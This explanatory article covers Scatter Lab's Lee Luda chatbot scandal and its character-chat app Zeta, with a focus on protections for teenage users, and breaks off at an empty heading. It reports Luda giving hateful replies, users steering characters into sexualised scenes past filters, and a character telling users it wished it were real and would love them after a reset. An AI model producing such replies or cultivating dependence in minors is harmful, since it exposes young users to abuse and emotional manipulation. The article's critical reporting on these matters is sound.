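# Kim Jong-yoon and Scatter Lab after Lee Luda: the character chat app Zeta and the safety of young users

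## From Lee Luda to a new product, 2021 to early 2024

Scatter Lab is a South Korean company that makes conversational AI. Kim Jong-yoon is its co-founder and chief executive. The company became widely known for Lee Luda, usually just called Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. It launched Luda in December 2020 and withdrew it 20 days later after a scandal over private data and abusive speech. In April 2024 it launched Zeta, an app in which people write stories by chatting with AI characters. In this format, known as character chat, a language model plays a fictional character, often one that another user has made. Zeta became one of the most heavily used AI apps in South Korea, especially among people in their teens and twenties. Legislators, the country's content regulator and Apple have since considered how well it protects minors.

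In 2011, years before Lee Luda, Kim was building Textat, a website that estimated from a user's text messages how much the other person liked them. Hwang Sung-gu, an engineer, was then planning a start-up in the next room of a business incubator. He told the Korean developer site Yozm IT (요즘IT) in 2022 that the test version drew enough visitors to crash, and that Kim asked for help. Hwang meant to stay a month but became chief technology officer. A second app, Science of Love, worked on the same principle. Users exported chat logs from KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messenger, and paid for a report on whether the other person had romantic feelings for them, based on such things as reply times and who texted first. Every log also contained the other person's messages, though that person had no part in the transaction.

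### The scandal of January 2021

Scatter Lab used those logs to build Luda. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the later privacy ruling, the company trained the chatbot's algorithms on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 users of the two apps. It then built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and Luda replied to people on Facebook Messenger with messages picked from that database.

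More than 750,000 people tried Luda within a month. Some set out to abuse it, and posts on online boards explained, with screenshots, how to turn it into a "sex slave". Others got hateful replies, including one in which the chatbot called lesbians disgusting. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reported Kim's reply to critics, posted on the company's blog in early January. Kim wrote that he had expected the abuse because earlier products had made it obvious that it would happen. The company had blocked certain keywords, but he conceded that this could not stop every inappropriate conversation. He proposed using the hostile messages as training material. He also rejected the comparison with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to make racist remarks in 2016, because Luda did not learn directly from its conversations. But if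 users had not taught Luda to talk like this, the fault lay in what the company had put into it.

Scatter Lab suspended the service on 12 January. Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* ("Iruda" is another spelling of "Luda") that the company issued its first official apology five days into the controversy. In the apology, the company admitted that it had failed to protect personal information in development records posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and offered to delete data only for users who asked.

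On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for eight violations of privacy law. It was the first time the commission had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Its central finding, on consent, was that nobody who logged in to analyse a romance could have foreseen Luda from the phrase "new service development" in the apps' terms. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists further violations: the company had left names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data, kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent. The GitHub files contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

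One of the eight findings was that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent. Its services did not check anyone's age at sign-up. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the accusation involved over 200,000 children. The finding matters more in hindsight than it did in 2021, when public anger was about privacy and hate speech and children were a secondary item in a long ruling.

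Users also sued Scatter Lab. About 300 people joined the suit at the start, according to Kang in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, and the case took more than four years. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court found for the plaintiffs. It rejected the company's two defences, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, that it had pseudonymized the data well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which needs no consent. The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won a person ($73 to about $290). Wooyoung Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July.

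### Rebuilding Luda

Scatter Lab's in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, later told Moon (2025) that the company "could not afford another mistake" (*This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*). The largest technical change was to stop Luda from repeating anyone's sentences. Kim described the plan in an August 2021 interview with the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, published in English as *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Kim Jung-min and Sarah Chea, 2021). The new chatbot would take only the structure of a sentence from the data and change the content. If the data contained "I'm still doing this", Luda might say "I'm working hard".

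The company said it had erased the old databases. It was still relying on Science of Love users for data, but was asking for their consent again under new terms. Kim did not say in the interview whether it would also ask the other person in each chat. He promised stricter de-identification than the government recommended, with regular reviews by outside experts. But he still disputed part of the scandal. He said that 19 of about 20 notorious screenshots were faked or showed only masked text, and that the company had stripped letters and numbers from the old reply database so that phone numbers and passwords could not leak. The commission's finding about unmasked names and addresses concerned the training data, so both accounts can be true, though the difference gave little reassurance to users whose private messages had gone into the model.

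Luda officially returned on 27 October 2022, on the company's own messenger app, Nutty. A generative model called Luda Gen1 now wrote each reply on the spot. A separate model checked users' messages for sexual content, aggression and bias. If it found any, Luda avoided the subject or gave a prepared answer. For example, it would answer an attack on a minority with "Isn't that a prejudice?" Repeat offenders faced penalties. The design assumed that harm would likely come from users, which was reasonable after the events of January 2021, but it offered less protection when users themselves were at risk.

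With the launch, the company reported that 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe, against a target of 99%, according to Seungjin Lee in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. That is about one unsafe reply in 227. In the same announcement, the company reported a 67% rise in the share of users who exchanged more than 300 messages on their first day. At the average rate, such a user would receive at least one unsafe reply that day. The average is also a poor guide to what determined users could get Luda to say, and such users had caused much of the trouble the first time. The other problem had been scale, as 820,000 people came to use the original Luda. Kim told the JoongAng Ilbo that about 2,000 people had tested it for six months before its launch and that the company had drawn its list of banned words from their chats.

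Luda had meanwhile become the standard Korean example in debates about AI ethics. Oh, in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (2025), calls the affair a "pivotal moment" that opened a nationwide discussion. In August 2022 Scatter Lab drew up a chatbot ethics checklist with the Ministry of Science and ICT and two public technology institutes. The same bodies held a policy forum that month, which Cha covered in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*. In September 2023 KISO, the Korean internet industry's self-regulation body, issued what it described as the first ethics guidelines for chatbots from a private organisation (KISO, 2023). Scatter Lab sat on the committee alongside the internet companies Naver and Kakao. Members apply the guidelines voluntarily.

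Scatter Lab still attracted investment. In April 2023 SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, put 15 billion won into the company, as *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab* reported. This was roughly 145 times the privacy penalty. The two firms planned a service for "empathetic conversations". That September Scatter Lab opened PingPong Studio, a platform for other businesses to build their own characters, with tools against abusive language. It ran on PingPong-1, a small language model that costs less to adapt than a large one. A new character took two or three months to make. SK Telecom was the first customer, and Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* describes the three characters it added to its assistant, A.Dot: Gil Bitna, a fearless job seeker, the blunt and lively Yuk J, and the caring Kang Haru. Kim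 named five industries that might want such characters, including games, education and mental health care.

### Kim's case for an AI friend

Kim made his fullest argument for all this in the JoongAng Ilbo interview, seven months after the withdrawal. Asked why he carried on, he spoke of an "inequality of relationships". He said good relationships shape people's happiness, their self-esteem and even how hard they try when life is difficult. But people find it hard to accept others without regard to looks or social position, so some get far less affection than others. Governments can do something about unequal incomes, he argued, but they have no policy that gives people someone who loves them as they are. He believed an AI, "paradoxical as it may seem", could fill that gap, and he called the work his vocation.

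His evidence was the letters that users sent after the shutdown. One wrote that Luda had congratulated them on their birthday when their own parents had not, and asked what they should do without her now. For such people, Kim said, Luda was "the only friend that loved them". The letters are good evidence that some users were very lonely and that the chatbot mattered to them, but weaker evidence that it did them good, since people who felt worse or no different after using it had little reason to write. Kim also passed over a danger shown by the birthday letter, whose writer had come to depend on a friend that the company could, and did, switch off.

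He was more forthcoming about other risks. He conceded that the list of banned words had been "insufficient" and that an AI could not yet judge its own biases. He said discrimination depends so much on context that he wanted three people to check each piece of data. He agreed that complying with privacy law would not be enough if the people who supplied the data still felt it was theirs. He did not concede that designing Luda as an obedient, cute 20-year-old woman was sexist, and replied that women in their twenties and thirties, including the product manager, Choi Ye-ji, had developed her. Neither dependence nor the age of users came up in the published excerpts, although the privacy ruling on children's data had been issued only three months earlier.

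By the relaunch, Kim had widened his ambition for Luda from lonely people to everyone. He now wanted it to become an AI friend "who helps everyone live a happy life". Researchers could test whether Luda has that effect on people.

### What happened to students who talked to Luda

*Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (2025), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, describes a study run in the autumn of 2023 by a team from the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) and Korea University. The team asked university students who had never used Luda to chat with it at least three times a week for four weeks. They turned away 19 applicants who reported suicidal thoughts. The final sample was 176 people, half of them women, with an average age of 22.6. Each received 50,000 won for finishing. The students filled in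 standard questionnaires at the start, after two weeks and at the end.

Average loneliness fell from 27.97 to 26.39 points, and social anxiety from 25.3 to 23.2. Both changes were statistically significant but small, about a seventh of the standard deviation in students' scores at the outset. Participants' loneliness remained well above the average of 21.46 found among Korean students in earlier research. Depression, general anxiety and stress did not change. Both negative and positive feelings declined.

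In its press release, UNIST reported average reductions of 15% for loneliness and 18% for social anxiety, but the averages in the paper work out at about 6% and 8%. UNIST also reported that the chatbot helped resilient people more, whereas in the paper higher resilience was associated with slightly higher loneliness at the end. Anyone who cites this research in support of AI friends should use the paper's numbers.

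Even those results cannot show that Luda caused the improvement, because the study had no control group. The four weeks fell early in the autumn term, when students may grow less lonely anyway as they settle in, and people who volunteer at a low point tend to return to their usual state. Controlled studies of other chatbots have had mixed results. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a Chinese study of severely lonely students, in which those who used the companion app Replika improved more over five months than those who received standard psychological support. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot...?*, assigned 296 new university students to two weeks of texting with a chatbot or a stranger, or to writing a short journal entry. Texting the stranger worked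 better than texting the chatbot. Kim's argument assumes that no human alternative is available, but this result suggests that a willing stranger, where one can be found, is the better remedy.

The students' written comments are in some ways more informative than the scores. In the Luda study, 59 mentioned empathy and 25 said that Luda listened, which fits Kim's claims about it. But 54 complained that it forgot what they had told it, 13 complained that it messaged them too often, and 10 mentioned flirting, with some saying that Luda treated them too much like a lover. The students were adults, and the company had written Luda to be kind.

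Teenagers on Zeta are in a different position from the study's participants, none of whom were under 18. Zeta's users make many of its characters, and Moon found a school bully and an obsessive gang boss among the most popular. Users spent an average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day on Zeta in June 2025, whereas Luda's users had averaged about 16 minutes in 2023. The researchers had also screened out people with suicidal thoughts, for whom a bad reply could matter most, and switched off the tested app's paid gifts and games. The study's four weeks were too short to show whether attachment to a chatbot crowds out other friendships, and none of the questionnaires measured dependence. The researchers warned that compulsive use might be a risk for socially anxious people, the group whose scores had improved.

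## How Zeta works, who uses it and how Kim describes it

Zeta's focus on storytelling was unplanned. Jung Ji-su, its product lead, told Moon that Scatter Lab had expected people to enjoy a slightly greater variety of characters. Instead, users wanted to invent the characters themselves and play the lead in a continuing story.

Creators, who are often ordinary users, set up the stories on Zeta. When a reporter tried the app for The Asia Business Daily's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults*, one of the scenarios on offer was an ex-boyfriend who texts while drunk. To make a character like this, a creator enters a name, a picture and some traits, such as that he is proud and still jealous. She also writes the opening situation, perhaps that it is two in the morning and he has just sent his first message. She then publishes the character, setting and opening situation together as what Zeta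 calls a "plot".

Another user finds the plot and answers the message. She can write stage directions as well as speech. The app's language model then writes what the ex-boyfriend says and does next, based on the creator's description and the conversation so far. The creator doesn't write this reply, and the next person to open the plot will probably get a different one. If the user dislikes the reply, she can edit it or have the model write another, and if she is stuck, the app suggests an answer. She has to pay or watch advertisements to keep going.

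### A small model and billions of replies

Zeta runs on Spotwrite-1, a small language model that Scatter Lab developed itself, partly to reduce the cost of each reply, as Moon explained in a later article. A small model has relatively few parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A model repeats its calculations for every word or part of a word it writes, so having fewer parameters reduces the computing needed for each reply and lets one chip serve more people at once. Scatter Lab also doesn't pay another company for access to a model. In September 2024 it moved Zeta to Kakao Enterprise's cloud service, which cut the cost of a chat session by a third, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ScatterLab Zeta switches to AI-specialized 'KakaoCloud'*.

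Figures in Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025) show that each reply must cost the company very little. In mid-2025 Scatter Lab reported more than 2.3 billion "conversations" a month. With 1.1 million monthly users, that is about 2,000 per user, so a "conversation" must mean a single exchange. Revenue for the latest quarter was about 5.2 billion won, and the operating margin of 17% implies costs of roughly 4.3 billion won. Spread over the quarter's 6.9 billion exchanges, the company's total spending, including salaries, was about 0.6 won per exchange, or less than a twentieth of a US cent. If computing alone had cost one won per reply, it would have exceeded the company's revenue.

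Small models tend to know less about the world than large ones, but that matters little in fiction. "Accuracy is not the point," Jung told Moon. She said Zeta was fun because it was unpredictable. The app often shows users two replies and asks them to pick one, and Scatter Lab retrains the model on their choices, a loop Jung calls a "data flywheel". This is an efficient way to learn what people enjoy reading, but a user who picks the more exciting reply is not judging whether it suits a 15-year-old. The training could therefore make the characters more intense unless the company corrects for it.

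Scatter Lab has added sound and pictures to Zeta's text chats. In September 2024 it introduced a paid feature that reads characters' lines aloud (Ko, 2024, *S.Korean AI content platform Zeta surpasses 1 mn users*). By October the app was generating background images to match a story's location, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Zeta' with AI Character Conversations Reaches 1 Million Users*. In 2025 Scatter Lab added a "Snapshot" button that draws the current scene.

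Zeta added a visual novel mode on 23 September 2026. Visual novels are games in which the player reads a story over illustrated scenes and makes choices. 이 (2026), in *스캐터랩 '제타', AI 캐릭터 대화 따라 표정·배경 바뀐다*, reports that characters change expression as the conversation develops and the background changes when they go somewhere new. The AI draws new characters as they enter the story. The mode also has menus of choices and dice rolls, and creators can design outfits for characters and sell them to other users. Kim called the mode an important turning point that would make the characters more immersive.

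### Counting the users

Published figures for Zeta's size differ by millions, mostly because they count different things. Sign-ups include every account ever opened, even those no longer used, while monthly users are people who used the app in a given month. Scatter Lab publishes its own count of monthly users, and the research firm WiseApp estimates the number in South Korea from a sample of smartphone users. WiseApp's estimates, such as the one in TMTPost's *Korean AI Chat App “zeta” Surpasses ChatGPT in Usage Time in October* (2025), are about three times as high as the company's count.

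| Date | Users | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1 million | Sign-ups | The Asia Business Daily |
| June 2025 | 3 million | Sign-ups | Financial News |
| June 2025 | 1.1 million | Monthly users, company count, region not stated | Financial News |
| June 2025 | 3.04 million | Monthly users in South Korea, WiseApp estimate | Moon |
| August 2025 | About 900,000 | Monthly users, company count, region not stated | Moon |
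| October 2025 | 3.36 million | Monthly users in South Korea, WiseApp estimate | TMTPost |
| About January 2026 | 1.5 million | Monthly users worldwide, of whom 1.1 million in South Korea | Moon |
| September 2026 | Over 13 million | Sign-ups worldwide | 이 |

Reported sign-up figures also conflict. *Gen Z picks Zeta* (Jie, 2025) gives a total of over 3.9 million for late May 2025, more than the company announced for June. The article also dates the launch to 2023, a year too early, so the company's figure is safer to use.

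In October 2024, 87% of Zeta's users were in their teens or twenties and 65% were female. Later reports put the share in their teens or twenties at about 90%. The share of minors is less clear. In September 2025, Moon reported that most of the 900,000 monthly users were thought to be under 20, but the company did not disclose the exact share. A figure attributed to Scatter Lab a year later put users aged 19 or under at 380,000 of 1.48 million, or about 26%, but a headline of 1 October 2026 put teenagers at half of all users (이 (2026), in *'10대 이용자 절반' 제타 국감 증인 출석…AI 스타트업 업계도 촉각*).

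The 2025 estimate was probably too high, or it and the 26% cover different groups. If both were right, the number of users under 20 would have fallen from at least 450,000 to 380,000 while the total grew by almost two-thirds. The 1.48 million is close to the worldwide total from the start of 2026, so it may include Japan. Safe Mode, the default setting, does not require users to prove they are adults, so a count of minors may depend on the ages people chose to enter. If all 380,000 lived in South Korea, they would still equal about a tenth of the country's 3.6 million 12-to-19-year-olds.

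### How long they stay

Zeta is best known for the time people spend on it. By WiseApp's estimate, South Koreans spent 73.62 million hours on Zeta in October 2025 and 48.28 million on ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had more than six times as many users. That is about 22 hours per Zeta user and just over two per ChatGPT user.

At a parliamentary hearing on 12 October 2026, the legislator Lee Ju-hee said people had spent 110 million hours on Zeta that February, more than twice as long as on ChatGPT, according to 서 (2026), in *제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지⋯플랫폼 책임 도마(종합)*. Dividing this by the company's 1.1 million monthly users in South Korea gives 100 hours per user for the month, or about 3.6 hours a day.

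The two figures date from about the same time, but one probably should not be divided by the other. The origin of the 110 million hours is unclear, though it looks like another WiseApp estimate. Financial News' *Should I Buy Samsung Electronics or Not?* (2026) gives WiseApp's total for ChatGPT in January 2026 as 3.4 billion minutes, or about 57 million hours, roughly half of Lee's figure for Zeta. If Lee's figure is also from WiseApp, it should be divided by WiseApp's own count of users, which was 3.36 million the previous October. The average then drops to about 33 hours a month, or 1.2 hours a day. Edaily's *한 달 40시간 푹 빠졌다”… 챗GPT 누르고 네이버웹툰 턱밑까지 온 ‘제타’* (2026), from July, gives 40 hours a month in its headline, much nearer to 33 than to 100.

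These figures are rough. Mobile Index, a rival tracker, put ChatGPT's use in October 2025 at 23.83 million hours, half of WiseApp's figure for the same month, according to *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* (최, 2026).

Daily averages can mislead too. Mobile Index reported 2 hours and 46 minutes of use a day for June 2025, while WiseApp reported 17.3 hours for the whole month, or about 35 minutes a day. This may be partly because a daily average can leave out people who did not open the app that day. In a job advertisement with figures from January 2025, Scatter Lab reported about two and a half hours of use a day but just over 12 hours a week, which makes sense if a typical user opens Zeta five days a week. So a user who spends nearly three hours on Zeta on the days she opens it may still average far less over a month. Even so, the lower estimate for February 2026 averages more than an hour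 a day across all monthly users, including people who tried the app once and left.

Japan is Zeta's second market. Scatter Lab introduced the app there in May 2024, a month after the Korean launch, without major changes. By the end of 2025 it had more than 200,000 daily users in Japan, and its December revenue there passed 1.1 billion won, according to DigitalToday (2026). The company forecast over 20 billion won from Japan in 2026, almost as much as its total revenue for the first 11 months of 2025. Kim said growth was faster in Japan than in Korea, and set a goal of 100 million users worldwide. Zeta has since opened in the United States, where the company expects to earn more from advertising.

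### Kim's case for Zeta as entertainment

In 2021 Kim argued that an AI friend could love people whom others overlooked, but he has presented Zeta as entertainment. At the SK AI Summit in 2024 he gave a talk on the "secret" of AI entertainment that people use for two hours a day. According to the summary in Class Central's *제타*, most generative AI was meant to make people more productive, whereas Zeta offered them a new kind of entertainment. In October 2026 he again described the app as a new form of entertainment, in which the user becomes the protagonist of the story (이 (2026), in *韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다*).

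Scatter Lab's job advertisement made the comparison with fiction more bluntly, describing Zeta as "not an AI character chat app" but a service that could replace web novels and webtoons (online comics). Unlike a web novel, which the author finishes and readers then consume, a Zeta story is generated while the reader plays, and any answer can change its course.

This claim has some merit. Users can rewrite a character's lines, which they can't do with a friend, and Zeta's bullies and gang bosses are stock figures from web novels. The claim is also easier to defend than the one Kim made for Luda, because a story only has to be enjoyable, while an AI friend for lonely people ought to make them less lonely.

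But users can treat a character in a story as a companion. One of Zeta's most popular characters, a tragic romantic lead called Kwon Seo-hyuk, said he wished he were real when reminded that he was an AI, and promised to keep loving the user after a reset. Jung said that some users had spent more than 1,000 hours with a single character over eight months, or about four hours a day. Lee Chang-ho, a senior researcher at the National Youth Policy Institute, told Moon that teenagers were using Zeta as a companion. He also thought that acting out a violent or erotic scene was more intense than watching one. His team surveyed nearly 6,000 students in early 2024, before Zeta became popular, so these views are expert judgement, not findings about Zeta's users. The news article *이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"…김종철 "법 개정·보완 노력* (안 and 서, 2026) also described Zeta as designed for emotional bonds like those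 with a friend or lover. Kim's label does not rule out such bonds, since people have always grown attached to fictional characters, and Zeta's characters can reply.

### Fun, advertising and long hours

Kim said in Moon's later article that every interaction on Zeta costs the company money, so "an ad-supported model only works if users stay highly engaged". He said this was why the company focused so heavily on fun.

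Longer use brings in more advertising, but it also means more replies to pay for, so his reasoning holds only if an advertisement earns more than the replies between it and the next one cost. Spotwrite-1 makes that easier. If advertisements do earn more, every extra hour of use adds to profit and helps pay for salaries and training. Scatter Lab's *zeta*, the app's page in Apple's store, also lists a pass at $14.99. Longer chats by subscribers only add to the company's costs, but heavy users are presumably the most likely to buy a pass.

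Scatter Lab made its first quarterly profit from Zeta in late 2024. From January to November 2025 it reported revenue of 22.9 billion won ($15.6 million) and an operating profit of 2.6 billion won, a margin of about 11%, down from the 17% it had announced in July. Revenue averaged a little under a dollar a month for each of the 1.5 million monthly users.

Scatter Lab earns its money from the same long use that worries its critics. In the job advertisement, the company wrote that it measures fun by the time users spend in the app, and that the new hire's team would work to increase that time. Its careers page lists more than two hours of daily use as an "Impressive Service Metric". Lee Chang-ho asked what attachments teenagers form when they spend that long in a relationship "engineered for maximum engagement". Time spent is a poor measure of fun, because it also counts the hours of users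 who would like to stop. But novelists also want people to keep reading, and long use does not prove harm.

Kim came closest to replying in October 2026, when Scatter Lab announced a daily time limit for minors. He said that because Zeta was a new form of entertainment, it was important that young users could enjoy it safely and healthily, and he promised to improve the protections for them. He did not say whether the company would continue to use hours spent in the app as a measure of fun.

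## Zeta's first safeguards and their critics, 2024 to summer 2026

A character chat service can look for harmful content in the character's written definition, the user's messages and the model's replies. With the drunk ex-boyfriend, for example, the company could read the creator's description before she publishes it, whatever another user types to him, and each reply before it appears. Another character chat service, Melting (2026), applies its rules to creating and sharing characters as well as to conversations.

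The definition is the easiest of these to check because it is short, it exists before anyone chats, and one check covers every later user. But there are too many definitions for people to read closely. Creators had made about 1.4 million characters on Zeta by October 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily, or roughly 7,000 a day since the launch.

Checking a character's definition before publication can stop characters built for abuse, but it cannot determine what the model will later generate, because each reply also depends on the conversation and partly on chance. A user can take a harmless character that passed the check, such as a shy classmate, and steer it toward harmful content in small steps, or rewrite its lines so that the model continues from the edited version.

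So the service also has to check messages and replies while people chat. A keyword filter, which blocks listed words, costs little to run, but users can get around it by misspelling a word or describing an act without naming it. A detection model, a separate AI model that blocks messages it classes as harmful, can take context into account, but the company must decide how much certainty to require before a message is blocked. Requiring less certainty stops more harmful stories but also interrupts more harmless ones. Fiction makes this harder, since a death threat may be a villain's line. A model that checks each message separately can also miss a scene that turns sexual over 20 messages.

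Zeta's users sent about 970 million messages in September 2024, or about 370 a second, so software has to do nearly all of the moderation. Casual chat may also need more moderation than other uses of AI. Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot-User Dialogues*, found significantly more harmful speech in conversations with a chit-chat chatbot than with a large language model service. Most of the harmful speech was toxic or profane, and it was most frequent around dawn. The study did not cover Zeta.

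### The safeguards in order

By October 2024, six months after the launch, Zeta had keyword filtering, abuse detection models, a "three-strikes" rule for offenders and an emergency response system. The Asia Business Daily did not explain what counted as a strike or what the emergency system did. The rebuilt Luda had also included penalties for repeat offenders. Such penalties make sense when users cause the harm, but they don't protect a well-behaved user who receives a disturbing reply.

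Zeta also had a minimum age of 14. In September 2025 the company's lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told Moon that a separate "15+" guideline limited how strong the app's content could be. A 14-year-old could therefore use Zeta, although the company judged its content by a standard meant for people a year older. Apple's and Google's app stores rated the app 12+, below both the company's minimum age and its content guideline.

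The special protection in South Korea's privacy law also ends at age 14. The Youth Protection Act covers everyone under 19, but it was written for published material. The National Assembly Research Service concluded in a report, which 이 covered in July 2026, that people aged 14 to 18 fall into a gap between the two laws.

Zeta later had two settings, Safe Mode, which is the default, and Unlimited Mode, which is for adults. Safe Mode restricts content at the level of "media harmful to youth", a legal category of material that companies may not supply to minors. Scatter Lab promises Unlimited Mode users a "freer and more in-depth play experience" in its *zeta Usage Policy (for English Version Users)* (2026), updated on 14 August. The Safe Mode standard may be equivalent to the 15+ guideline, although it sounds looser. South Korean film ratings go straight from 15+ to adults only, so a scene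 too strong for a 15+ rating is restricted to adults.

To enter Zeta's Unlimited Mode, users must prove they are adults through a separate identity check, which in South Korea usually means matching a name and birth date to a mobile phone contract. Everyone else stays in Safe Mode. When Scatter Lab listed its existing protections in October 2026, as 이 reported, it mentioned no such check for the minimum age of 14. If the app relies on the birth date that users enter, a 12-year-old can get in by entering a false one. The adult check is much stronger, though it may not stop a teenager who borrows a parent's phone. In October 2026, the legislator Lee Ju-hee was still asking for a rule that would make operators verify ages and involve guardians, according to 안 and 서.

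The company listed two more protections without saying when either began. One is a permanent notice on the chat screen that the user is talking to an AI, which the company says is meant to keep teenagers from becoming too absorbed. Few users are likely to mistake the character for a person, and the notice does not stop them from growing attached to a character they know is artificial.

As the other protection, the app refers users to a counselling service when it repeatedly detects expressions of suicide or self-harm. One reason to wait for repetition is that characters in tragic romances often talk about dying, and users would soon learn to ignore a referral that appeared after every such line. But a teenager in real distress may mention suicide or self-harm only once. The app also has to distinguish what the user feels from what her character says, even when the words are identical.

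### A reviewer's test, April 2025

In April 2025 a reviewer for The Asia Business Daily tried Zeta and enjoyed it enough to want to keep chatting when there was work to do. The conversation flowed, and the characters understood even vague answers. But some swore at the reviewer. One, called "Runaway Girl Support", could follow the user home, and another, "Stalker An Sumin", installed a hidden camera in a men's locker room. The reviewer pointed out that such acts would be crimes in real life and that anyone aged 14 or over could use the app.

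For comparison, the reviewer typed profanity into the character chat of Naver Webtoon, an online comics service. Its characters objected with replies such as "You should watch your language". ChatGPT invited the reviewer to talk about anything that was bothering them.

Kim replied that Scatter Lab would "do our best to protect AI service users" by following ethical principles and adding safeguards. His published reply did not mention the swearing or the stalker. The company's ethics checklist, which Kim had presented in 2022 according to Cha, was a weak answer to questions about characters written by the public. It dated from a time when Scatter Lab's best-known product was a single character that the company had written itself.

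One reviewer's session showed that Zeta could let through swearing and a hidden-camera scene a year after its launch, when keyword filters and detection models were already running. It also suggested a failure at the first of the three places, because a check of character definitions could have flagged a character with "stalker" in its name. But Scatter Lab may have seen the character and decided that crime was acceptable in a story, as it often is in films for 15-year-olds.

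The session cannot show how often a typical user meets such scenes. The comparison with the other services was also unfair. On Naver Webtoon the reviewer swore and watched the response, whereas on Zeta the complaint was about the characters' own language, and the reviewer does not say who swore first. ChatGPT was answering as itself, not playing a delinquent. A fairer test would send the same messages to similar characters on each service many times and count the results.

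### The company's standards and its critics, September 2025

In Moon's article for The Korea Herald five months later, Ha said Scatter Lab took its standards from web novels and games and applied thresholds similar to those for a 15+ film. This approach follows from Kim's description of Zeta as entertainment. In its usage policy, the company likewise compares Zeta to comics, films and games, which it says needed time to gain social acceptance too.

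Outside bodies review films and games, but none rated AI chat services, so Scatter Lab both wrote the 15+ guideline and decided whether Zeta met it. A film standard is also hard to apply to Zeta, because a film board can watch the whole film before release, while a Zeta story does not exist until someone plays it. A rating body could still test popular characters in a large sample of conversations, including some in which testers push for forbidden content, and publish how often the app fails.

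Moon's article described a small test of this kind. The newspaper subscribed to the ad-free version and chatted with Ha-rin, a shy transfer student who sends late-night messages. She was easily nudged into exchanges that were obviously sexual in undertone but never explicitly pornographic. Moon did not say which content setting the tester used, or whether Zeta already had two, so the result may not describe what a 15-year-old would have seen. Still, Ha-rin is a good example of a character whose description looks harmless but whose conversations may not be. Stopping these exchanges would have depended on checks of messages and replies, which failed to do so.

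"I would not say our filters are perfect," Ha told Moon, adding that no system could be flawless with 2.3 billion conversations a month. Scatter Lab also admits in its usage policy that its safety measures cannot anticipate every situation, and it asks users to cooperate.

No filter is perfect, but users and parents also need to know how often this one fails, and Ha gave no figure. In 2022 the company had reported that about one in 227 of Luda's replies was unsafe. At that rate, 2.3 billion monthly exchanges would include about 10 million unsafe replies. If Zeta's filters let through only one in a million, there would be 2,300 a month, and Ha's description of the system as not perfect would fit either number.

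Lee Chang-ho, the youth policy researcher who told Moon that teenagers used Zeta as a companion, had a more basic objection. In his institute's survey, most students used generative AI for about half an hour a day, mainly for homework, but he thought Zeta belonged to "a completely different psychological terrain", where teenagers "cannot tell where the algorithm ends and their own feelings begin".

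If Lee is right, a content rating measures the wrong thing. The character Kwon Seo-hyuk's promise to go on loving a user after a reset contains no sex, violence or swearing, and would be allowed in a film for any age. A lonely 15-year-old who hears such promises for hours every day might still come to depend on him. Better filters would not help her, because they would have nothing to block. But Lee's claim about what teenagers can and cannot tell apart is sweeping, and many of them may treat Kwon as they would the hero of a novel.

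Lee Sun-goo, who teaches science and technology policy at Yonsei University, told Moon that existing law was enough to punish Scatter Lab over Luda because that was a simple case of data misuse. But Lee thought fixed rules alone could not deal with overuse, sexualised role play and blurred emotional boundaries, and wanted a framework of broader principles, which South Korea did not have. The National Assembly Research Service noted in 2026 that the laws on online content restrict access to posts and other published material, so they are hard to apply to a private conversation that a model generates in real time.

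### The 2025 summons

Kim did not take part in the September interviews, but the National Assembly's committee for science, technology and communications summoned him to its October 2025 parliamentary audit, the yearly hearings at which legislators question officials and other witnesses. According to 이, the committee was concerned about sexual and violent content on Zeta. It expected more than 20 general witnesses, including company executives, on 14 October, as Asia Business Daily's *[2025 Audit] Netflix, Meta, Google, Apple* (2025) reported.

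A quarrel between two legislators dominated the audit. On 14 October Kim Wooyoung of the Democratic Party disclosed an insulting text message from Park Junghoon of the People Power Party, along with Park's phone number. They were still arguing on 16 October, when the chair suspended the morning session after about 40 minutes and sent reporters out of the room in the afternoon, according to Asia Business Daily's *[2025 Audit] Ruling and Opposition Parties Clash Again Over "Pathetic"* (2025). The audit broke down, and no one questioned Kim Jong-yoon. The committee summoned him again the following autumn, after Zeta had grown considerably.

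### What surveys of teenagers show

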